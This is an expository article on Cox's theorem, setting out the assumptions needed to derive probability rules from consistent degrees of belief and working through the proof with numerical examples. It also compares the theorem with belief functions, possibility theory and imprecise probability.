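# Cox's theorem: what must be assumed to derive probability from consistent reasoning, and whether real systems meet the assumptions

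## What Cox's theorem says

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability about degrees of belief, meaning how strongly a person or machine holds a proposition to be true when the available information does not settle the matter. According to the theorem, anyone who measures degrees of belief with numbers that meet a short list of consistency conditions is already using probability theory, though perhaps on an unfamiliar scale. Richard Threlkeld Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the first version in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946) and developed it further in a short book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). Later writers made hidden assumptions explicit and weakened others, so several theorems now share the name. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003), a tutorial, uses "Cox's theorem" for all of them.

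### The question Cox asked

Orthodox statistics treats a probability as a long-run frequency, so the rules of probability follow from counting. If 60 days in 100 are cloudy, and it rains on half of the cloudy days, then 30 days in 100 are both cloudy and rainy, which matches 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But people also want to reason about claims that don't belong to a series of repeated trials, such as whether a particular defendant is guilty, and a critic can fairly ask why a rule for counting days should govern such beliefs. Cox wanted to derive the same rules for degrees of belief without appealing to frequencies.

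Cox was arguing against the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who defined probability statistically. Venn had listed several sources of uncertain conclusions (testimony, memory, conflicting arguments, long calculations) and doubted that one set of laws covered them all. Cox looked for a structure common to the cases on the list. One of his examples is the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville, who reported that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. To believe the report, one must first believe that Sir John wrote from memory rather than imagination, then, supposing he did, that his memory was sound, and then, supposing that too, that somebody had really seen the Ark. A long bank statement has the same structure, since an error in any one addition makes the total wrong, and so does a long run of luck at cards.

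Cox used such cases to support an axiom about "and", which says that belief in two claims together depends only on belief in the first and belief in the second supposing that the first is true. He used conflicting arguments to support an axiom about "not", which says that belief in a claim determines belief in its denial, because whatever makes the claim more probable makes the denial less probable.

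Some notation makes this exact. Let Bel(A|X) stand for the degree of belief in proposition A given information X, with nothing yet assumed about how such degrees behave. (Older papers call it plausibility.) Cox's axioms become two equations:

Bel(not A|X) = S(Bel(A|X))

Bel(A and B|X) = F(Bel(A|B and X), Bel(B|X))

Here S is the negation function and F is the conjunction function. The equations are stronger than they look, because the same S and F apply to every subject. If a forecaster's belief in rain and a juror's belief in guilt have the same value, their beliefs in "no rain" and "not guilty" must also have the same value.

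### The theorem and the choice of scale

Suppose that F and S exist, and that the further conditions listed at the end of this section hold. Then there is a continuous, order-preserving function p that turns every belief value into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0 exactly when the information rules the proposition out, and 1 exactly when the information establishes it. In between, it obeys two rules:

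p(Bel(A and B|X)) = p(Bel(A|B and X)) × p(Bel(B|X))

p(Bel(not A|X)) = 1 − p(Bel(A|X))

These are the product rule and the negation rule of ordinary probability, and the rest of the elementary theory follows from them. "A or B" is the negation of "neither A nor B", so the two rules determine the belief in "A or B". "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so writing the product rule in both orders and setting the results equal gives Bayes' theorem. To prove the theorem, one works out which functions F and S can respect such equivalences without contradiction.

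A measure of belief is isomorphic to probability when a one-to-one rescaling like p turns it into a probability. Cox compared the choice of scale to the choice between giving a stairway's steepness as an angle and giving it as the ratio of rise to width.

Odds are the most familiar alternative. Suppose a traveller thinks it an even bet that her first train will run on time, and 3 to 1 that she will make her connection if it does. She reports beliefs as odds, so her two numbers are 1 and 3. Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1+x). Converting both numbers to probabilities, multiplying, and converting the product back to odds gives her conjunction function:

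F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y)

Her negation function is S(x) = 1/x, since odds of 3 to 1 for a claim are odds of 1 to 3 against it. Her belief that the train is punctual and she makes the connection is therefore 3 × 1/(1 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. In probabilities, the same calculation is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which corresponds to odds of 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The rule xy/(1+x+y) is multiplication of probabilities expressed in odds, though without an explanation it might look like a rival to probability theory. Belief could also be measured by the logarithm of the odds, which Good (1950) called "plausibility" in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*.

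| Scale | Connection, if the train is on time | Train on time | Both | No connection, if the train is on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Per cent | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Odds | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Natural logarithm of odds | 1.10 | 0 | −0.51 | −1.10 |

Certainty has infinite odds, which conflicts with the assumption that every degree of belief is a real number. Van Horn points out that this is harmless, because one can always map such a scale to a finite interval without changing the order.

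Some rules for combining beliefs cannot be turned into probability by changing the scale. One example is the rule that the belief in "A and B" equals the smaller of the two input beliefs. Under this rule, two equal beliefs of middling strength combine to a belief of that same strength. Multiplication would give a smaller value, because any number strictly between 0 and 1 shrinks when multiplied by itself, and no relabelling of the values can remove this difference. The theorem therefore does exclude some rules, and the dispute is over whether its conditions justify excluding them.

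### Why Jaynes and AI researchers cared

The physicist Edwin Jaynes did more than anyone to make the result famous. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, describes a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewels. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is a thief. This is good reasoning, but the conclusion doesn't follow with certainty. The man might be the shop's owner, on his way home from a masquerade without his key, rescuing his stock after a passing lorry threw a stone through the window. To find the rules for this kind of reasoning, Jaynes asked what rules designers should give an imaginary robot, partly to avoid disputes about how human brains actually work.

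Drawing on Cox's theorem, Jaynes called probability theory "extended logic" because it also covers propositions that the available information neither proves nor refutes. He wrote that its rules are "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" and that any rules that conflict with them violate some elementary requirement of rationality. He also held that, by Cox's theorems, standard statistical methods such as confidence intervals must give absurd results in extreme cases.

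That last step goes too far. The theorem is about numbers meant as degrees of belief, and a statistician who reports a confidence interval may not mean it as one. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) otherwise agrees with Jaynes but distinguishes confidence in this sense, which is a rule for when to act as if a hypothesis were true, from probability, which measures how plausible the hypothesis is. The broader claim of uniqueness depends on whether the theorem's conditions are justified, and Van Horn, though sympathetic to the theorem, concedes that he cannot make a compelling case for all of them.

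The question was practical for artificial intelligence researchers, because a program that has to act on incomplete knowledge needs a way to combine uncertain premises. Besides probability, they could choose from several methods, including belief functions and possibility theory, which both describe uncertainty about a proposition with a pair of numbers. A proof that every consistent method is equivalent to probability would have settled the choice. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, who called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument for the use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory".

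People still use the theorem this way. In evidence law, relative plausibility theory describes a verdict as a comparison between the prosecution's explanation and the defence's. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, invokes Cox to argue that such comparisons, once they meet "minimal" coherence conditions, amount to posterior odds, meaning the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities given the evidence. This is true only after the plausibilities are rescaled to probabilities. If the two explanations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their ratio is 3, but a juror who states the same beliefs as odds has 1.5 and 0.25, and a ratio of 6. The proofs also need stronger conditions than "minimal" suggests.

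### The contrast with betting arguments

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also derived the rules of probability for beliefs, but he started from wagers. In the version that Terenin and Draper describe, you name a price for a promise to pay one unit of money if A turns out true, and your opponent then chooses whether to buy that promise from you or make you buy it at that price. Suppose you name 0.6 for "rain" and 0.6 for "no rain". The opponent sells you both promises for 1.2, pays out 1 whatever the weather, and keeps 0.2. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the rules of probability protect you from a sure loss of this kind.

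De Finetti's betting argument requires stakes, an opponent, and a willingness to take either side of a bet at a single price. Cox's theorem requires none of these, which makes it attractive for beliefs on which nobody would or could bet. But it assumes that the functions F and S exist, which de Finetti's argument does not.

### What even a perfect version leaves open

Even if every condition held and every proof were complete, Cox's theorem would fix only how beliefs combine, not the starting beliefs. Suppose two jurors agree that the evidence is 20 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. If one starts with a probability of guilt of 0.01 and the other with 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives about 0.17 for the first and about 0.95 for the second. Both jurors have reasoned consistently.

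Cox showed that his own rules forbid giving every proposition a probability of 1/2 when one knows nothing about it. By the product rule, the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times that of B given A, and also the probability of B times that of A given B. If A and B both started at 1/2, B given A would therefore always be exactly as probable as A given B. But if a card from a full pack is the king of spades, it is certainly a spade, whereas if it is a spade, the chance that it is the king of spades is one in thirteen. Cox concluded that with no information at all, only logical truths and contradictions have definite probabilities.

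Jaynes, the theorem's leading advocate, used other principles to set starting probabilities, chiefly maximum entropy. This principle selects, from all the probability assignments that fit the available information, the one that is most uncertain by a standard measure. He considered such principles "fully half of probability theory" as applications need it, which would leave Cox's theorem covering the other half.

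The rules can still limit a probability when the inputs are too vague to give exact numbers. In one of Cox's examples, someone says that at least three other candidates are each likelier than a certain politician to win a nomination, and that even if nominated he would have no better than an even chance of election. Only one candidate can be nominated, so his chance of nomination is below 1/4, and his chance of winning office is below 1/8.

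The theorem also doesn't cover how beliefs should change over time. It relates Bel(A|X) to Bel(A|B and X), and a system can hold both beliefs at the same moment. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 this morning, and 0.8 on the supposition that dark clouds appear. Dark clouds appear, and she moves to 0.5. Her morning and afternoon beliefs can both fit the rules, but she has violated a further principle, conditionalization, which requires her new belief in rain to equal her earlier belief on the supposition of clouds. That principle needs its own defence. Costa cites one by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who showed in 2006 that conditionalizing is the policy that maximizes the expected accuracy of one's beliefs, on suitable measures of accuracy.

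Terenin and Draper note that Jaynes's version of the theorem yields all the standard axioms of probability except countable additivity, the rule for summing the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive cases.

### The assumptions in plain words

Cox presented his argument as needing two axioms and the algebra of logic, but a full statement of it needs more assumptions. The list below follows the five requirements in Van Horn's guide.

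1. One real number per belief. A single number captures how strongly the system believes A given X, so any two beliefs are comparable.
2. Respect for classical logic. Every proposition is either true or false, logically equivalent propositions get equal belief, and logical truths get the highest value.
3. A negation function. The belief in A fixes the belief in "not A", and when the first rises the second does not rise with it.
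4. A conjunction function that is continuous and strictly increasing. The belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in B and the belief in A given B. It does not jump when they change slightly, and it rises whenever either of them rises, provided the other is above the value for impossibility.
5. Enough propositions. The situations that the system can consider must be varied enough for belief values to occur in nearly every combination. A finite domain, meaning a set of finitely many possible cases and hence finitely many distinct propositions, may fall short. Two dice have 36 possible outcomes and so about 69 billion distinct propositions, but under a fixed state of information even those leave gaps between the belief values, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern built a finite counterexample that exploits such gaps.

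## How the derivation works

The proof of Cox's theorem turns a few elementary facts of logic into equations for the conjunction function F and the negation function S, then solves them. The facts are that "A and B and C" means the same however one groups it, that "not not A" is the same claim as A, and that there are two ways to describe the case where B is true and A is false. Solving the equations takes more effort, as does making sure they hold for enough values. If we grant all five assumptions for now, Van Horn's version of the proof, which borrows from earlier ones by Jaynes and by the mathematician Jeff Paris, runs as follows.

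The derivation is easier to follow with numbers that aren't already probabilities, because otherwise every step seems to change nothing. Suppose a geologist reports the square of each of her probabilities. She gives the rock under a site a 0.8 probability of being porous, so she reports 0.64. If the rock is porous, she gives it a 0.5 probability of holding oil, and reports 0.25. If it holds oil, she gives a 0.5 probability that there is enough to pay for a well, and reports 0.25 again. Oil needs porous rock, so each claim presupposes the one before it.

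The product of two squares is the square of the product, so her conjunction function is plain multiplication, F(x, y) = xy. Her report for a denial is found by taking the square root of x, subtracting it from 1 and squaring the result, which gives S(x) = (1 − √x)². She therefore reports 0.64 for "porous" and 0.04 for "not porous". These add up to 0.68, so a colleague who took them for probabilities would object.

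### Grouping three claims

Take any three claims A, B and C, and give short names to three beliefs:

x = Bel(A|B and C and X)

y = Bel(B|C and X)

z = Bel(C|X)

One way to reach the belief in "A and B and C" is to work out the belief in "B and C", which is F(y, z), and then join A to it. This gives F(x, F(y, z)). Another way is to work out the belief in "A and B" on the supposition of C, which is F(x, y), and then join C. This gives F(F(x, y), z). Logically equivalent propositions get equal belief, so the two results must agree:

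F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

This property of F is called associativity, and the equation is a functional equation, meaning that its unknown is a function. The geologist's rule satisfies the equation. With her three values, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.64, one grouping gives 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 and the other gives 0.0625 × 0.64 = 0.04.

Some rules for combining degrees of belief seem sensible but are inconsistent. For example, F(x, y) = xy[1 + (1 − x)(1 − y)] gives conjunctions a little more credence than multiplication does. It is continuous and strictly increasing, and if one input is 1 it returns the other, as it should. But with x = 0.5, y = 0.5 and z = 0.8, F(x, F(y, z)) is 0.2816 and F(F(x, y), z) is 0.2844, so anyone using the rule would hold two different degrees of belief in the same proposition.

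The grouping argument proves associativity only for constrained triples, which are triples of belief values that occur together along a chain of nested propositions, as the geologist's three values do. The next step of the proof requires the equation to hold for every triple. The proof therefore assumes density, meaning that constrained triples come arbitrarily close to every triple of values between impossibility and certainty. Any such triple is then the limit of a sequence of constrained triples. The two sides of the equation are equal at every triple in the sequence and, because F is continuous, they are also equal at the limit.

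This is the first of two places where the proof shows that an equation holds for values that occur, then uses it for all values. Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that this step can fail on a finite domain, and that the theorem can then fail too. The density assumption doesn't require every number to be a possible belief, however. In Van Horn's version, all beliefs could be rational numbers.

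The range of allowed inputs can change the solutions of a functional equation. Terenin and Draper give the example of Cauchy's equation, g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). If x and y must be rational, the only solutions are g(x) = cx for a constant c. If they can be any real numbers, there are also highly irregular solutions, unless g must also be continuous.

### From associativity to multiplication

Mathematicians knew the associativity equation long before Cox. Jaynes, in *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft chapter of his book, traces it to a paper of 1826 by Niels Henrik Abel. The result that the modern proof needs comes from János Aczél, whose book on functional equations lists 98 works on this one. Aczél proved that if F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, then there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g with

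g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y)

On the scale g, then, combining two beliefs is addition. Exponentials turn sums into products, so if w(x) stands for e raised to the power g(x), combining beliefs on the scale w is multiplication:

w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

Aczél's proof fills eleven pages, but one can see why such a scale exists by building it like a ruler. Any belief value u strictly between impossibility and certainty can be marked 1/2. Combining u with itself gives F(u, u), which is marked 1/4. Combining that with u gives a value marked 1/8, and so on. Because F is associative, four copies of u give the same value whether one joins them one at a time or in pairs, so the marks are unambiguous. The ruler also needs marks above 1/2. Since F is continuous and strictly increasing, there is exactly one value v with F(v, v) = u, and it is marked √(1/2), about 0.71. Repeatedly combining values and finding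 values like v makes the marks as dense as one likes, and continuity determines the marks for the values in between.

The traveller who reports odds is a good test because her rule, F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y), doesn't look like multiplication. The ruler starts at odds of 1, with the mark 1/2. Combining 1 with itself gives 1/3, combining 1/3 with 1 gives 1/7, and combining 1/7 with 1 gives 1/15. The marks for these odds are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which are their probabilities. Going up the ruler, the value that combines with itself to give 1 is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.71.

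The starting mark of 1/2 was a lucky choice. If the ruler had started with 1/3 at odds of 1, the next marks would have been 1/9 and 1/27, and F would still have been multiplication on that scale. The rule for "and" doesn't determine which scale is right. The rule for "not" does that later in the proof.

The construction also depends on F being strictly increasing. If F instead takes the smaller of two beliefs, combining u with itself gives u again, so repeating the step never adds a second mark to the ruler.

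Applied to beliefs, Aczél's result is the product rule:

w(Bel(A and B|X)) = w(Bel(A|B and X)) × w(Bel(B|X))

Van Horn calls the values of w "proto-probabilities". Jaynes says in *The Quantitative Rules* that the product rule is sufficient for consistency as well as necessary. A conjunction of seven claims can be broken down in thousands of ways, and if the product rule holds, they all give the same value. The geologist's F is already multiplication, so her reports can serve as proto-probabilities unchanged, and a colleague who checked only her conjunctions would find nothing unusual.

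### Why certainty becomes 1 and impossibility 0

Let D be a logical truth, such as "the rock is porous or it isn't", and let A be any claim that isn't impossible. "D and A" is the same proposition as A, and D stays certain when one supposes A. The product rule therefore gives

w(Bel(A|X)) = w(certain) × w(Bel(A|X))

Dividing both sides by w(Bel(A|X)) leaves w(certain) = 1.

For the other end of the scale, let A be impossible and let B be some uncertain claim. "A and B" is impossible too, and A remains impossible on the supposition of B, so

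w(impossible) = w(impossible) × w(Bel(B|X))

The last factor is less than 1 because w is strictly increasing and reaches 1 only at certainty, so the equation holds only if w(impossible) = 0. Van Horn reaches the same conclusion by contradiction. If impossibility had the value 0.25, the density assumption would imply that there are claims A and B, where A has a value near 0.4 and B has a value near 0.4 given A. Their conjunction would then have a value near 0.16, making it less credible than an impossibility.

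Both end values are partly conventional. Cox at first left a constant in the product rule and showed that it equals the value of any certain claim. Someone who speaks of "three chances in ten" has set this constant at 10. Jaynes notes in *The Quantitative Rules* that one could also use a decreasing scale, from 1 for certainty to infinity for impossibility. Taking reciprocals converts it to the usual scale.

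### Two equations for "not"

From here on, measure every belief on the scale w, so that combining beliefs is multiplication, and let S be the negation function on that scale. Denying a claim twice restores it, so

S(S(x)) = x

Van Horn assumes only that S never rises when its input rises. Because S(S(x)) = x, S must also be strictly decreasing: if two different inputs shared an output, applying S to that output would have to return both inputs. S also has no jumps, because every belief value is the output of S for some belief value, so a jump would leave a gap with no belief values in it, which the density assumption rules out.

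Cox describes the double-negation equation as a rather weak restriction. The functions 1 − x, (1 − √x)² and (1 − x)/(1 + x) all satisfy it. To restrict the function further, the proof computes the belief in "B and not A" in two ways. Let y be the belief in B, and x the belief in "A and B". By the product rule, the belief in A given B is x/y.

The direct route multiplies the belief in B by the belief in "not A" supposing B, which gives y·S(x/y).

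The indirect route starts from the claim that A and B are not both true. Call this claim N. The belief in N is S(x). "B and not A" is the same proposition as "B and N", so its value is S(x) times the belief in B supposing N. To find that last belief, begin with its denial. If B is false then N is automatically true, so "not B and N" is simply "not B", which has the value S(y). Dividing by the belief in N gives S(y)/S(x) as the belief in "not B" supposing N. Applying S gives the belief in B supposing N. The two routes must agree:

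y·S(x/y) = S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x))

Let B be "the site holds oil", which the geologist puts at 0.16, and let A be "there is enough oil to pay for a well", which she puts at 0.04. The direct route gives 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, then S(0.25) = 0.25, and finally 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. The indirect route starts with S(0.04) = 0.64 and S(0.16) = 0.36. It then gives 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, S(0.5625) = 0.0625, and finally 0.64 × 0.0625 = 0.04. Her strange rule for denials is consistent with her rule for conjunctions.

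The function (1 − x)/(1 + x) fails the same test. With x = 0.25 and y = 0.5, the direct route gives about 0.167 and the indirect route about 0.171. Someone who multiplied degrees of belief for "and" and used this function for "not" would get back the value she started with after negating twice, but she would reach two different degrees of belief in "B and not A".

This is the second place where the proof extends a result from values that occur to all values. Both routes compare beliefs in actual propositions, so they establish the equation only for pairs x and y that arise from some A and B. Density and the continuity of S then extend it to every pair with 0 < x ≤ y < 1. The double-negation equation needs the same extension. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), found no discussion of Cox's results, except Paris's, that mentioned the need for the longer equation.

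### Choosing the power

The two equations leave very little freedom. Every solution has the form

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

for some positive number m, or equivalently x^m + S(x)^m = 1. Cox found this family in 1946, and Jaynes derives it by a different argument in *The Quantitative Rules*. With m = 1 it is the ordinary rule 1 − x. With m = 1/2 it is the geologist's rule. With m = 2 it is √(1 − x²), the rule of someone who reports the square roots of her probabilities.

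So the values of a belief and its denial on the scale w may not sum to 1, but their m-th powers do. The m-th powers still obey the product rule, because the power of a product is the product of the powers. The m-th power of w therefore obeys both the sum and product rules of probability.

Van Horn finds the right power from the fixed point of S, which is the value a with S(a) = a. It belongs to a claim that one believes exactly as strongly as its denial. There is only one such value, since S falls steadily from 1 to 0 while its input climbs from 0 to 1. In probability theory the fixed point is 1/2, so Van Horn takes the power r that sends a to 1/2:

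r = log(1/2)/log(a)

and defines p(x) = w(x)^r. On the scale p, the negation function satisfies both equations and has its fixed point at 1/2. Paris proved that 1 − x is the only continuous, strictly decreasing function from 1 down to 0 that does this. The general formula agrees, because its fixed point satisfies a^m = 1/2, and a is 1/2 only when m is 1. The outcome is the negation rule, which many authors call the sum rule:

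p(Bel(not A|X)) = 1 − p(Bel(A|X))

Since a lies strictly between 0 and 1, r is positive, but it can be above or below 1. Someone who reports the square roots of probabilities has a fixed point of about 0.71 and needs r = 2.

The geologist's fixed point solves (1 − √x)² = x, which gives √x = 1/2 and x = 1/4. The power that sends 1/4 to 1/2 is r = 1/2, so taking square roots corrects the geologist's numbers.

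| Claim | Her report | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| The rock is porous | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| The rock is not porous | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The site holds no oil | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| It holds oil, but too little to pay | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| It holds enough oil to pay | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Exactly one of the last three claims is true. Her reports for them add up to 0.44, and their square roots add up to 1. Her colleagues could have worked this out without knowing her habit. They would need to see that her conjunctions multiply and that she reports 0.25 for a claim whenever she reports 0.25 for its denial.

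A proof of this kind would be worthless if its assumptions contradicted one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. Van Horn addresses this by pointing out that his requirements can all hold together in ordinary probability theory, if we treat states of information as probability distributions and adding information as conditioning.

### Cox's derivatives, and what replaced them

Cox solved the equations with calculus instead of Aczél's theorem. He assumed that F and S are twice differentiable, meaning that each has a definite slope everywhere and that the slope changes at a definite rate. For F he also needed the second derivatives to be continuous.

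His argument for F, as he gave it in his 1961 book, is short. Write F₁ and F₂ for the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, and G for the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and with respect to y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

G(x, F(y, z))·F₁(y, z) = G(x, y)

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

G(x, F(y, z))·F₂(y, z) = G(x, y)·G(y, z)

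If x stays fixed, the left-hand sides are the slopes of a single function of y and z in the y and z directions. Differentiating the y slope with respect to z must give the same result as differentiating the z slope with respect to y. The y slope equals G(x, y), which doesn't contain z, so both results are zero. The z slope, G(x, y)·G(y, z), therefore doesn't depend on y. For plain multiplication, G(x, y) is x/y, so the product is x/z.

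The variable y can drop out only if G(x, y) has the form c·H(x)/H(y), where c is a constant and H is a function of one variable. Integrating then gives a scale on which F(y, z) is y times a power of z, up to a constant factor. Substituting this into the associativity equation shows that the power must be 1, which gives the product rule.

Cox treated S in a similar way. He differentiated its equation until each side depended on a different combination of the variables. The two combinations can vary independently, so each side must equal a constant. Integrating twice then gives x^m + S(x)^m = 1.

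Opinions differ on how restrictive this smoothness assumption is. Jaynes calls it "a very innocuous step" in *The Quantitative Rules*, since he would have rejected the whole theory if it had led to functions without derivatives. Halpern accepts differentiability as a reasonable technical restriction, though a less compelling one than continuity. He also notes that it excludes the rule that takes the smaller of two beliefs, because that function is not differentiable where its inputs are equal. A defender of the rule could fairly object that this is a weak reason to reject it.

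Requiring smoothness also excludes some harmless scales. Suppose somebody reports a probability p as p up to 1/2 and as 2p − 1/2 above that, so that certainty is 1.5. Her reports are just relabeled probabilities, but her negation function has a corner at 1/2, so Cox's proof doesn't cover her scale. Aczél's theorem does, because it only needs F to be continuous and strictly increasing.

Cox's original proof already relied on some of the newer assumptions without stating them. Van Horn examined the appendix to Cox's 1946 paper and found that the proof requires F to be strictly increasing in both inputs or strictly decreasing in both, and the slope of S never to be zero. Paris's 1994 proof states all its conditions, and Halpern called it the only correct and rigorous proof he knew of.

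| | Cox | Paris | Van Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on F | Twice differentiable | Continuous and strictly increasing | Continuous and strictly increasing |
| Condition on S | Twice differentiable | Decreasing | Never increasing |
| Why the equations hold for all values | Direct assumption | Density assumption | A dense set of values, any three of which occur together |

Paris also showed that if every value between impossibility and certainty can occur, and not just a dense set of them, one can derive that S is decreasing instead of assuming it.

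Cox's entry in the last row has been disputed. Halpern at first wrote that nobody who had proved a version of the theorem, including Cox, seemed to notice that associativity must hold for all values. Paul Snow pointed out in 1998 that Cox's 1946 paper assumes this. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew the charge but thought that the assumption made matters worse. A smooth F that is associative everywhere is already multiplication on some scale, without any assumption about belief. Halpern could see no reason to impose the equations on every value except that they provably hold for some.

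That criticism seems right. If the density assumption holds, the equations follow from what a consistent reasoner believes about actual propositions. Otherwise, Cox has to stipulate how F and S treat numbers that may never be anybody's degree of belief.

### From "and" and "not" to "or"

The rule for "or" needs no further assumption. Write p(A) for p(Bel(A|X)) and p(A|B) for p(Bel(A|B and X)). "A or B" is false only when both claims are false, so

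p(A or B) = 1 − p(not A) × p(not B|not A)

By the negation rule, p(not B|not A) is 1 − p(B|not A). Multiplying out gives

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A)

The product rule, taken in the other order, turns the last term into p(B) × [1 − p(A|B)], which is p(B) − p(A and B). Hence

p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

If A and B exclude each other, the last term is zero and their probabilities add. Applying the rule to one more claim at a time extends this to any finite number of mutually exclusive claims, a property called finite additivity. The proof goes no further, because a finite number of steps can't cover an infinite list. To get countable additivity, Terenin and Draper add a condition on how belief behaves along infinite sequences of propositions.

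## The assumptions that belief is one number and follows classical logic

Cox's theorem assumes that a reasoner represents each belief with a single number and gives logically equivalent propositions the same number. Critics have rejected both assumptions. Van Horn regards the first as arguably the most basic difference between the Bayesian approach and its rivals.

Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a reasoner with one number per belief can compare any two propositions. She must judge whether rain in Lima on Friday is more likely than Homer having been blind, less likely, or equally likely. This assumption is called universal comparability. The negation function S adds the assumption that her belief in A determines her belief in "not A". Van Horn treats the two assumptions as a pair. If beliefs in A and "not A" could vary independently, describing her uncertainty about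 A would take two numbers.

### Three theories that use more than one number

Suppose you are about to draw one ball from an urn of 30. Ten are red, and the other 20 are yellow or green in unknown proportion. If you see no reason to favour yellow over green, you will give each colour a probability of 1/3. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, object that these equal numbers have different grounds, because you know how many balls are red but not how many are yellow.

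In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, the reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes, and leaves weight on a whole set when she has no evidence for how to divide it. Here she puts 1/3 on red and 2/3 on the set "yellow or green". Her belief in a proposition is the total weight on sets that guarantee it, so she has belief 0 in yellow, 0 in green, and 2/3 in "yellow or green". A second number, called plausibility, is the total weight on sets that don't rule the proposition out, which is 2/3 for yellow.

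No negation function S fits these beliefs. Her belief in yellow is 0 and her belief in "not yellow" is 1/3. Her belief in blue is also 0, since the urn holds no blue balls, but her belief in "not blue" is 1, so S(0) would have to be both 1/3 and 1.

Possibility theory also uses two numbers, possibility and necessity, which *The Geometry of Knowing* (Jah, 2026) defines as follows. Each outcome has a possibility between 0 and 1, and the best-supported outcome has possibility 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities. The necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility of "not A". For the urn, one could give yellow and green possibility 1 and red possibility 1/3. Then "yellow" and "yellow or green" both have possibility 1, but "not yellow" has possibility 1, while "neither yellow nor green" has possibility 1/3. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed the theory, describe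 the possibilities of an event and its contrary as "but weakly linked" in a passage that Van Horn quotes.

Necessity and possibility serve as lower and upper limits on probability, and for this urn they are less precise than the available information. The count fixes the probability of red at 1/3. But either red or "not red" must have possibility 1, so red has either possibility 1 or necessity 0, and the two limits can't both equal 1/3. For the same reason, they can't both equal 1/2 for a coin known to be fair.

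The third approach, imprecise probability, represents belief with a set of ordinary probability distributions. The urn could contain any number of yellow balls from 0 to 20, so the reasoner keeps 21 distributions, one for each possible composition. *Plausibility measures on test spaces* (2015) describes an ordering in which proposition B is at least as likely as proposition A when every distribution in the set gives B at least as high a probability as A. By this test, "yellow or green" is likelier than red. Yellow and red are incomparable, because yellow is less likely than red if there are 5 yellow balls and more likely if there are 15.

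| Method | Red | Yellow | Not yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability, colours treated alike | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Belief function (belief to plausibility) | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Possibility theory (necessity to possibility) | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Set of probabilities (lowest to highest) | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |

The disagreement over S is clearest when new evidence arrives. A defender of belief functions gave a medical example in *Re: About Cox approach*, a message in an e-mail discussion of the theorem. A doctor has belief 0.95 that a patient doesn't have lung cancer and belief 0.000001 that he does, and leaves the remaining weight uncommitted. She then learns that he has a cough. She might raise her belief in cancer to 0.00001, taking the extra weight from the uncommitted part, and keep her belief in "no cancer" at 0.95.

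Van Horn argued in the same discussion that this kind of revision conflicts with deductive logic. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so any evidence for one is evidence against the other. He wrote that raising one belief and leaving the other alone would require admitting that both claims might be true together.

I'd be a mistake to accept that argument as it stands.

The doctor's numbers measure how much evidence supports each claim, and a cough can support cancer without reducing the support for "no cancer". The two beliefs would contradict each other only if they could add up to more than 1, which the theory forbids. The cough does lower the plausibility of "no cancer", from 0.999999 to 0.99999, so the claim's belief and plausibility together reflect the evidence against it.

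### Life near Sirius

Shafer's main reason for wanting two numbers was that one number can't represent ignorance. For example, most people have no idea whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If they divide their belief equally between "life" and "no life", life gets 1/2. If they instead divide it equally among life, planets without life, and no planets, life gets 1/3, although they have learned nothing new about Sirius. With a belief function, all the weight stays on the full set of possibilities, so the belief in life is 0 on either list.

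Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information. The second list has no entry for life without planets, so anyone who writes it must know that life requires a planet. Different information can lead to different probabilities without any inconsistency.

A later theorem makes this reply exact. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, replaces Cox's assumptions with four others:

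1. Logically equivalent descriptions of a problem give equal beliefs.
2. Defining a new symbol changes no belief about the old ones.
3. Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
4. If A implies B, but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less credible than B.

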